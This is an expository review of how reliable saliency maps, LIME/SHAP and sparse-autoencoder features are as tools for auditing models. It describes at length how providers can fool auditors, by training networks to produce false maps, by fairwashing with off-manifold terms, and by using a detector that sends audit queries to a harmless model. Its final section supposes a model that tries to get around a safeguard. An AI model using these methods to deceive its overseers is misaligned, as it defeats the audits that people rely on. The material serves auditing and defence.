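According to Sarpong and Commey, the two papers together show that the attribution can change by an arbitrarily large amount. That is too strong for the plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network, because the network has a finite Lipschitz constant K and its gradients can't differ by more than 2K. An attacker can, however, choose almost freely which picture the map shows.

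### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the manipulation to the shape of the surface of equal output, the set of all inputs with the same score. A manipulated image must stay on or very close to this surface. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, much as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to a path that stays at one height. Where the surface curves, the gradient changes direction even though the score stays the same.

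Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to a length of 1, which does not affect the relative importance of the pixels. For two nearby inputs p and p₀ on the same surface, their theorem is

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface. In plain words, the map can change only as much as the surface can bend over the distance travelled. On a circle with a radius of 10 the curvature is 1/10, so moving one unit along the circle changes the scaled gradient by at most 0.1. On a flat surface the map does not change at all.

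In the lender's rule, the inputs with a rating of 1.00 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The two applicants are on either side of this corner, 0.02 apart along the lines. All the turning happens at the corner, where the curvature is infinite, so the formula sets no limit on how much the map can change. ReLU networks have many such corners. The theorem therefore applies to networks built with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU whose parameter β controls how sharply it bends. The largest curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, so rounder units guarantee a more stable map. Some smoothing methods rely on this.

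The theorem limits how much a map can change but does not prove that a map will change that much. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so a limit above 2 excludes nothing. The theorem also measures the distance between images along the surface. Two nearly identical images can be far apart along a strongly curved surface, so even a modest curvature permits very different maps. To get a limit on the change per unit of input, an auditor would need to know how much longer the path along the surface is than the straight line between the images. The proof covers only the gradient. The other methods were also vulnerable in the experiments, but they have no corresponding guarantee.

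### Transformers

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are old, and transformers now dominate computer vision. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured the maximum sensitivity of 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers or hybrids. The table gives the averages for some of the methods. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of all the layers, and it can be used on only one of the networks.

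| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – |

On ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, the plain gradient is 3.5 times as sensitive as on ResNet-50. EfficientViT-B1, also a transformer, has values close to those for ResNet-50, so the result does not show that transformers in general have less stable maps. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues do not try to separate the effect of size from that of design. They drew only three altered copies per image from a single random seed, so the true maxima are probably higher. Maximum sensitivity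 also does not depend on the predicted label, so the averages may include copies that the network classified differently.

Attention rollout is the most stable entry in the table, but its maps are nearly flat. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64 percent of the photographs, compared with about 61 percent for a randomly placed point. That is nearly as useless as returning the same map for every image. Flatness alone doesn't make a method uninformative, though. RISE produces even flatter maps on ViT-B/16, and its highest-scoring pixel was inside the box 73 percent of the time.

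Some of the instability comes from the explanation method rather than the model. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map by weighting a late layer's feature maps by their gradients. Its variant Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from higher derivatives and divides by a quantity that can pass through zero. Nishankar and colleagues reran both on 100 photographs with ViT-B/16. The median sensitivity was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and for one photograph Grad-CAM++ reached 523. On ResNet-50 the two methods were about equally stable. An auditor who sees a value like 523 should try another method before concluding anything about the model.

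Measured stability can depend as much on the software as on the method. In the main benchmark, plain Grad-CAM had an average sensitivity of 1.94 on ViT-B/16. In the rerun, which used a different implementation and may have read from a slightly different point in the network, the average was 0.27. A provider that reports a stability score should have to name the implementation and layer it used.

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared eleven methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP (a model trained to match images with text), using only images that the model classified correctly. The methods differed much more in stability than in faithfulness. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM tied with a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on average rank over six measures of quality, but Grad-CAM's sensitivity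 was 0.40 and the combination's was 0.15. A provider could report the shared rank and omit this difference. The methods also ranked differently on the vision transformer and the image part of CLIP, although the two have the same design. Training therefore seems to affect which explanation methods perform well, and a stability result for one model is weak evidence about another model of the same type.

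Deliberate manipulation also works on newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on three attribution methods. The attack changed the maps more for transformers than for other networks. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), imperceptible changes to images made the explanations of vision-language models, which process images and text together, misleading while the predictions stayed correct. That attack did not need full access to the model.

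### JPEG compression and other ordinary noise

Images can change by accident, even when an auditor doesn't expect anyone to tamper with them. Hospitals compress scans to save space, and scanners differ in contrast. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared these accidental changes with deliberate ones in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (2026). They used images of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, and tested four convolutional networks and four transformers.

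The researchers' cleanest test of JPEG compression used chest X-rays, which VGG-16 classified as normal or pneumonia. Its accuracy was 95 percent on the original images and 96 percent after compression. The table gives the average similarity between the saliency maps before and after each change. The first three columns use structural similarity, which rates how alike two pictures look from 0 to 1. The last column uses region agreement, the researchers' own measure, which blurs both maps slightly before comparing them so that importance on neighbouring pixels counts as similar. The deliberate changes moved each pixel value by at most 2 on the scale of 0 to 255 and did not change the label.

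| Method | JPEG | Lower contrast | Deliberate change | JPEG, region agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The JPEG figures cover the whole test set, including any X-rays whose predicted label changed, but those X-rays can't account for the result. With only two labels, the prediction changes when the network is wrong about exactly one of the two versions. It was wrong about 5 percent of the originals and 4 percent of the compressed images, so at most about 9 percent of the predictions changed. Even if the maps for all of those had a similarity of zero, the average for the rest would be below 0.4 for the plain gradient.

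For the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, ordinary JPEG compression damaged the maps about as much as the deliberate change did. An auditor who works from re-saved copies may therefore see quite different maps from those the provider saw. Compression is still not as dangerous as an attacker, since it can change a pixel by more than 2, and an attacker can also choose where the map goes. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the deliberate change did much more damage than compression, so testing these methods only with ordinary noise would give a misleadingly good result.

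SmoothGrad is far more stable under compression than the plain gradient when measured by structural similarity (0.91 against 0.35), but the two are equal by region agreement (0.69), shown in the last column. A doctor who wants to know roughly where in the lung the evidence lies might gain little from SmoothGrad's higher structural similarity. Repetto and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the measure by the kind of stability one needs.

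Their results for skin lesions are weaker evidence about maps that change while the prediction stays the same. Compression reduced the accuracy of the four convolutional networks on these images from between 91 and 93 percent to between 73 and 83 percent. Many of the maps therefore changed along with the prediction, and a faithful map may have to change when the prediction does. The chest X-ray results with speckle noise have the same problem, because the noise cut the accuracy of VGG-16 to 66 percent.

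For the transformers, Repetto and colleagues used two methods designed for that architecture. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention, and LibraGrad modifies how gradients pass back through the network. On chest X-rays with a standard vision transformer, structural similarity after JPEG compression was 0.77 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for LibraGrad, while accuracy was again slightly higher than on the original images. After deliberate changes, similarity was 0.27 for LibraGrad and 0.92 for AttnLRP. On retinal scans, the AttnLRP maps hardly changed, with similarity between 0.96 and 1.00 for the four transformers.

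AttnLRP may be hard to manipulate, or the search may have been too weak to find the worst change. On the chest X-rays, compression moved AttnLRP's maps further than the search did. Either compression changed the images by more than the search was allowed to, or the search missed a damaging change within its limit. An auditor would need to repeat the search with other methods before accepting 0.92 as close to a worst case.

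### Language models

The evidence for language models is less direct, partly because the mechanism doesn't fully apply to text. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers can jump in the same way as the gradient of an image score. But a user can't change those numbers slightly, because replacing a word moves the embedding a long way, and most of the points in between don't correspond to any word.

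This limits the value of some stability tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds random noise to the embeddings and records how much each token's score varies, which tests the model on inputs that no one could type. Its second, more realistic test changes a sentence from the active to the passive voice, matches the corresponding tokens and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The paper's method did better than the alternatives on both tests, which is encouraging, but these results come from the method's developers and need confirmation by others.

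A person can also deliberately reword a text so that the explanation changes but the prediction does not. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) cites an attack of this kind that Ivankay and colleagues published in 2022. Their rewording preserved the text's meaning and kept the classifier's output stable, but significantly changed the scores of individual tokens.

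Ordinary paraphrases may disrupt explanations less. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that the ranking of the parts of a prompt and the list of the top five stayed similar on average after paraphrasing. The paper also argues that some of the remaining change is justified, because new wording can alter how the parts of a prompt depend on one another, and a good attribution should then change too. An auditor therefore has to judge whether a paraphrase is close enough in meaning for the same explanation to apply, whereas one can usually argue that an imperceptible change to a photograph left its content alone.

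The test closest to what an auditor would do after an incident comes from *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which presents a tool that marks which turns of a conversation contain the evidence for a safety failure. The researchers paraphrased each user turn and left the assistant's replies unchanged. The tool's F1 score for finding the right turns, which combines the share of its marks that were correct with the share of labelled turns it found, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. Its F1 score for finding the relevant passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. These scores measure agreement with labels, not change in the explanation itself, so the tool could have switched from one wrong answer to another without affecting them. In conversations with no labelled evidence, it raised false alarms about as often after the paraphrases as before.

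## Explanations that are stable and false because the model was altered

The attacks described so far change only the input. A company under audit usually controls the model as well and can train it to produce false explanations for every input. A stability test will not detect this, because explanations that are all false in the same way hardly differ from one another.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) and an auditor would see the discrimination at once. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid, which in this example is always 40 percent of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − tax equals zero. The bank can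 therefore add any multiple of that quantity to the score without changing a single decision:

score = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − tax)

The gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which suggests that the decision depends on income and tax and hardly at all on gender. This gradient is the same for every applicant, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would return the same three numbers.

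The gradient is calculated correctly, since the new score would rise steeply if someone's income rose while their tax stayed the same. But no applicant can be in that position, so the gradient is a false account of why the bank refuses real people.

An auditor who watched the score instead of the explanation might notice that raising income by 0.01 without changing the tax raises the altered score by about 4, more than twice the gap of 1.8 between men and women. But the bank can use a smaller multiple. With 10 in place of 1,000, the gradient is (0.9, 4.1, −10), so gender still ranks last, and the same change in income raises the score by only about 0.04.

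### Directions that real data never take

A provider has the same freedom with neural networks. Almost any random setting of an image's pixels looks like static, and real photographs occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of possible images. Training determines the model's output on that surface, but not how the output would change in directions that lead away from it. For most data, far more directions lead away from the surface than along it.

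Suppose the surface has d dimensions and each input consists of D numbers. Anders and colleagues prove that for any target explanation t, there is a model g̃ that gives exactly the same outputs as the original on the whole surface, and whose gradient satisfies at every point x of the surface

(1/D) · Σᵢ (∂ᵢg̃(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

The left-hand side is the average squared difference between the gradient and the target, after the entries of both are scaled to absolute values of at most 0.5. If photographs of 150,528 numbers each varied in only 1,500 independent ways, this average would be at most about 0.01. The target can be the same map for every photograph.

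The theorem covers only points on the surface. A stability test that adds random noise moves the input off the surface, where the false explanation could change sharply. In the loan example it never does, and a provider who expects such a test can train the model to pass it.

Anders and colleagues also altered real networks, training classifiers for three standard sets of small images so that the saliency maps would show the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced the false map for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

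### Altered classifiers for large photographs

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already altered three widely used ImageNet classifiers. They trained each network further with an added loss term that rewarded misleading maps. In one version, they tried to make Grad-CAM highlight the border of the image wherever the object was. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images on which this worked, and the accuracy on the entire validation set. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

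| Network | Maps falsified | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Top-5 before | Top-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 92.0% | 91.6% |

Across all their versions, the altered networks lost around 2 points of top-1 accuracy and 1 point of top-5 accuracy, and at most 3.1 points of top-1 accuracy. An auditor who does not know the original network's accuracy would have no reason to be suspicious. In another version, the researchers swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. This worked on about 95 percent of test images for VGG19 with layer-wise relevance propagation, but failed almost completely for DenseNet121.

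The new maps would be correct if the altered networks had learned to use other parts of the picture. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to hide the most important regions. They disturbed the pixels of each image in the order given by the old map, by the new map, or at random, and recorded how much the network's score fell. Disturbing the pixels that the old map ranked highest lowered the altered network's score by almost the same amount as the original network's. Disturbing those that the new map ranked highest lowered the score less than disturbing random pixels. The altered network was therefore still using the old regions, and the new map was wrong.

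This is a faithfulness test, and an auditor could run its last part without the original network. It exposes DenseNet121's false maps, but a stability test probably would not. Heo and colleagues did not measure stability under input changes, but a map that highlights the frame of nearly every picture is unlikely to change much between two almost identical pictures.

They also altered a model that predicts people's income. Before the alteration, the explanation gave race and sex high importance. Afterward, the model was about as accurate, but the explanation no longer showed either as important.

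### Models that recognise LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020. The provider uses a detector to send real applicants' data to a biased model and artificial queries to a harmless model that ignores race. LIME and SHAP then mainly describe the harmless model, although decisions on real data remain almost exactly those of the biased one.

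Requiring stability does not help here either. When an auditor moves to a neighbouring applicant, the explanation method again sends most of its queries to the harmless model. If that model always relies on the same harmless feature, that feature will appear in the explanations for both applicants.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, rebuilt the attack using credit data and two criminal-justice datasets. They made ten altered models that decided real cases by gender or race alone, while LIME or SHAP ranked one or two decoy features as most important. They then checked which quality tests would score the true explanation above the decoy.

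Two common tests change the values of some features and record how much the model's output changes. The test that changes the features ranked as important in the explanation failed for three of the ten models, and the test that changes those ranked as unimportant failed for seven. On the credit data, for example, changing the decoy moved one model's output by 0.148 on average, while changing gender moved it by only 0.032. These tests query the model on artificial inputs, as LIME does, so the detector defeats them too. An auditor therefore can't assume that a faithfulness test that works on Heo and colleagues' networks will work on a model of this kind.

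Rawal and colleagues' own test uses only real cases. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases with the most similar values of that feature, and checks whether the model's answers for them predict its answer for the case at hand. In one model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending records, race correctly predicted 99 percent of the answers and the decoy 74 percent. The test scored the true explanation higher for all ten models, but each model relied on a single feature, which made the true explanation easy to identify. The test also measures whether a feature predicts the answers, not whether the model uses it, so an unused feature that closely tracks race could score almost as well.

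Carmichael and Scheirer look for the detector by comparing each of the model's answers with the answers for similar real cases, which the auditor has collected independently. If answers to artificial queries fit this pattern much worse than answers to real ones, the model probably processes the two kinds of query differently. Their defence then leaves the suspicious answers out of the explanation. On real datasets, the method detected the attack and revealed the hidden features, even though the auditor could only query the model.

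### Restricting the explanation to the data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of a gradient explanation that the provider can set freely. They project the gradient onto the data surface, keeping only its component along directions that real data can take. In the loan example, the projected gradient is about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both the original and altered scores, so gender again ranks first. In theory, any two models that agree on all the data have the same projected gradient.

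In practice the auditor has to estimate the surface. For two sets of simple greyscale images, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar. The researchers had much less success training a network to falsify the projected maps than the ordinary ones. They say that applying the method to data as complex as ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

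Projection also discards true information. A projected explanation will not show dangerous behaviour on unusual inputs, which is the main concern in some audits. The auditor should choose the data for estimating the surface, since a provider could otherwise influence which directions the projection keeps.

### Several methods, weights and training records

An auditor who compares several explanation methods can catch a careless provider. When Heo and colleagues trained ResNet50 to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame of the image, the attack fooled layer-wise relevance propagation on only 0.8 percent of images and the gradient method on none. But when they targeted layer-wise relevance propagation instead, the attack also fooled the gradient method on 81 percent of images and Grad-CAM on 42 percent. Methods that rely on the same gradients are therefore weak checks on one another. Differences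 between explanations are also poor evidence of tampering, because methods often give different explanations for unaltered models. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Schneider and colleagues used 35 other networks to look for falsified Grad-CAM maps and still concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject matter.

Some methods are harder to fool than others. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy on VGG19 to get convincing false maps from SmoothGrad, probably because they had to control the gradient at many points around each image instead of one. So smoothing can help, though it makes no difference in the loan example. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models trained to produce misleading Grad-CAM-type maps, and proposes a map based on the full decision instead of the score for one label. A provider who knows which map the auditor will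 use can presumably train against it too.

Access to the weights is not enough to reveal the alteration, since an auditor needs them just to compute the maps that Heo and colleagues falsified. Adding random noise to the weights did not reveal it either. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator could not find the hidden bias without the original model or the training data. With an earlier copy of the model, an auditor could check whether the explanations changed while the predictions stayed almost the same. A complete training record would show the penalty that rewarded misleading maps, but the provider keeps the record and can leave things out. Heo and colleagues did not test how often an auditor with either would detect the alteration.

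*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) computes a guaranteed upper limit on how much a gradient explanation can change if the weights change by no more than a set amount. An auditor with a trusted earlier version of the model could use this limit to show that a small update did not falsify the explanations. The limit does not help if the provider trained the model to mislead from the start.

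Inspecting the model directly can still reveal more than explanations do. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on explanations produced after the fact, even when the model's predictions are public. For the loan model, the auditor could switch the applicant's gender and see the score change by 1.8.

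### Tests that randomise the weights

An explanation can be false even if nobody has tampered with the model, because some methods produce convincing maps that barely depend on it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change. They also compare the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of one trained on the real labels.

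The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. Such a filter could do well on a stability test, since small changes to a photograph usually leave its outlines in place.

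For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, but the rank correlation fell to about zero when they accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the label. An auditor who only looked at the maps could have mistaken the randomised network for the trained one.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed.

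Weight randomisation can show that an explanation method is unsuitable, but it can't show that a model hasn't been altered to produce false explanations. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet Heo and colleagues falsified its maps on up to 97 percent of images in their picture-frame experiment. A falsified map can pass the test because it depends heavily on the weights, which the provider chose to produce that map.

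In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model labelled the autoencoders' features, and the researchers scored how well each label predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. However, features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

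In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the dictionary at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four dictionary designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well. A good score for the label "security bypass" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned such a concept.

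*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for every interpretability method, including circuits. An auditor could ask the provider to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model, and disregard any finding that is just as strong in the copy.

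## Why dictionary features switch on and off

A dictionary feature that passes such a comparison can still switch off when someone rewords the text. Suppose a "security bypass" feature is active while a coding model edits a configuration file, but inactive when the user phrases the same request differently. The model may have represented the two requests differently, or the feature may have been so close to its cutoff that a trivial change in the model's activation switched it off. To tell which, an auditor needs to know what determines which dictionary features are active.

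### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder usually works on the activation at one token in one layer of the model. In the small language model GPT-2, this activation is a list of 768 numbers, h. An encoder first computes a score for every feature in the dictionary:

a = W(h − b) + c

The matrix W has one row per feature, and b and c are lists of numbers fixed in training. A selection rule then keeps some scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature values f. A feature is active if its value is above zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M that contain 32,768 features, of which at most 16 are active at any token.

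A decoder finally rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training brings ĥ as close to h as it can while using few features. A feature flips when a change of input switches it from active to inactive, or the reverse. How easily features flip, and how much their values change when they do, depends on the selection rule.

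### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

The simplest rule is ReLU, which keeps every positive score. Replacing negative numbers with zero can't move two numbers further apart, so the feature values never change more than the scores do:

‖f(h) − f(h′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h − h′‖

Here ‖W‖, the norm of the encoder matrix, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a change in the activation. The feature values are therefore Lipschitz in the activation, and an auditor can calculate a valid constant from the dictionary's weights. The guarantee covers only the step from activation to features. If the model's activations change sharply with the input, the feature values can too.

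ReLU can make a feature's value too low when its concept is present, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. Suppose a feature's score is anywhere up to 1 when its concept is absent and about 3 when it is present. To keep the feature off when the concept is absent, the dictionary has to lower all the feature's scores by 1, so its value is about 2 instead of 3 when the concept is present. JumpReLU avoids this by leaving a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and setting it to zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, adopted it because it reconstructed activations more accurately than other recent designs with equally few active features. TopK keeps the k highest scores, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that it also reconstructs activations better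 than ReLU. Under both rules, however, a slight change in a feature's score can make its value jump from zero to well above zero, or back.

| Rule | Scores it keeps | Value just before a feature switches off | Can a rise in another feature's score switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive scores | close to zero | no |
| JumpReLU | scores above the feature's own threshold | close to the threshold | no |
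| TopK | the k highest scores, if positive | close to the kth-highest score | yes |

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 2.00 for "configuration file", 0.51 for "security bypass" and 0.50 for "routine maintenance". A slight rewording of the input swaps the last two scores, a change of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014. "Security bypass" then drops from 0.51 to zero in the output and "routine maintenance" rises from zero to 0.51, a change of √(0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.72. The output change is about 51 times the score change, and this ratio grows without limit as the two scores get closer, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. With ReLU, all three features would be active both times, and two of the values would change by 0.01.

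TopK values do not always jump. The dictionary also applies a ReLU, so a selected feature with a negative score gets the value zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kth-highest score is often negative when k is large. In that case, a borderline feature switches off when its own score falls below zero, and its value reaches zero smoothly.

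Under every activation rule, a feature switches abruptly between active and inactive. With ReLU, a score that falls from 0.001 to −0.001 makes the feature inactive, although its value has hardly changed. An auditor can avoid that jump by recording feature values instead of a list of active features, but only if the values are continuous. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) proposes a continuous design that adds a penalty on the squared feature values during training. The paper proves that the ideal feature values are then Lipschitz in the activation, and it reports competitive reconstruction on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

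### Changes in the model and changes in the selection

Li compared how much the features changed with how much the model's activation changed in small Pythia models. Each trial set one active feature in one layer to zero and recorded the effect on the next layer's dictionary. With five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, at least one feature switched on or off in 74 to 89 percent of trials. In those trials, the features that switched accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in feature values. With a pair of ReLU dictionaries, features switched on or off in 69 percent of trials but accounted for only 5 percent of the change.

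Li also used the decoder to convert the flips back into a change in activation. With TopK, this change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activation, compared with 0.045 times for ReLU. Much of the change in a TopK reading may therefore come from the selection rule, even when the model has changed little. Li altered the model's internals, not its input, so these figures do not show how often rewording a text has the same effect.

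How easily an active feature switches off depends on its active margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff for staying active. The cutoff is zero for ReLU and the feature's own threshold for JumpReLU. For TopK, it is the highest score among the rejected features, or zero if that score is negative. In the configuration file example, "security bypass" has an active margin of 0.01 under TopK and 0.51 under ReLU.

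For TopK, Li proves that the selected features stay the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the kth and the next-highest score, and by less than the kth score itself. An auditor could check this condition for any text, but it seldom allows much change. In the public dictionaries, the median gap was between 0.008 and 0.018, so the guarantee typically covers only score changes smaller than 0.004 to 0.009.

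Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found a median gap of only 0.0001 in a dictionary for a one-layer language model. They also trained dictionaries that add random noise to the scores before selection, and ran each token through them twice. At the lowest noise level, the two TopK runs shared 29 percent of the features selected in either run, compared with 71 percent for JumpReLU. One likely reason is that a JumpReLU feature flips only if its own score crosses its threshold, while a TopK feature can also lose its place to another feature. The test was severe, since even the lowest noise was at least about 80 times the gap at nearly every token. It also covered only one small model.

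### Names, commas and the word "Prompt"

JumpReLU and ReLU features also switch on or off when someone edits the text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 1,000 short texts without changing a target phrase, and compared the features active at the phrase's last token before and after each edit. They used 27 public dictionaries for eight language models with at most 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the average share of active features that switched off. Overlap is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one.

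| Edit | Example | Switched off | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% | 78% |
| Punctuation added | an extra comma | 19% | 69% |
| Instruction added | a request to restate and answer | 45% | 39% |
| Unrelated sentence added | a remark about an office window | 47% | 38% |
| Format label added | "Prompt:" before the text | 48% | 38% |

If an auditor pastes a logged conversation into a slightly different template, about half of the active features may switch off, even at a token that has not changed. The audit file should therefore include the exact text the model received, with all its formatting.

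These figures count every flip equally, whether a feature falls to zero from a tiny value or a large one. Some of the change in features probably also reflects a real change in the model. When Mei and Ma stopped the Pythia model from attending to an added unrelated sentence, the response of the features they were tracking fell to 5.5 percent of its original size. Attending to the extra sentence had changed the model's activations, so an accurate reading of them had to change too.

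### Feature sensitivity

To judge whether a feature is reliable, an auditor needs to know its feature sensitivity, which is how often it stays active when someone paraphrases the text. High feature sensitivity is good, whereas high maximum sensitivity means that an explanation is unstable.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests whether features activate on new texts similar to those that already activate them, a somewhat broader test than using paraphrases. It gives the example of a feature that seems to represent harmful requests. Reading the texts that activate this feature can't reveal which harmful requests fail to activate it. If it misses many of them, an auditor who relied on it would learn only how the model handles the requests that do activate it.

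For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten more with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. Human judges then compared the originals with some of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83 percent for passages that activated the feature. The failures therefore come mostly from the features rather than from badly written passages.

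Most features did well. But in a dictionary of about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A feature with a clear label may therefore fail to detect its concept reliably. Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a "math" feature may stay off in a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. An auditor who searched only for "math" would miss that passage.

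Larger dictionaries were less reliable. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that activated too rarely to supply 15 passages or that often switched off when they shortened the passage. This removed 51 percent of the features they examined in the smaller dictionaries and 79 percent in the largest.

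### Rare features

The rare features that this filter removes may be the ones an auditor needs most. Suppose a model tries to get around a safeguard in one task out of ten thousand. A feature that represents this behavior will almost always be inactive, and the auditor may want to use it to search logs too long to read. If its sensitivity is 0.6, the search could miss around 40 percent of the cases. A feature for computer code may be almost perfectly stable, but it would not help with this search.

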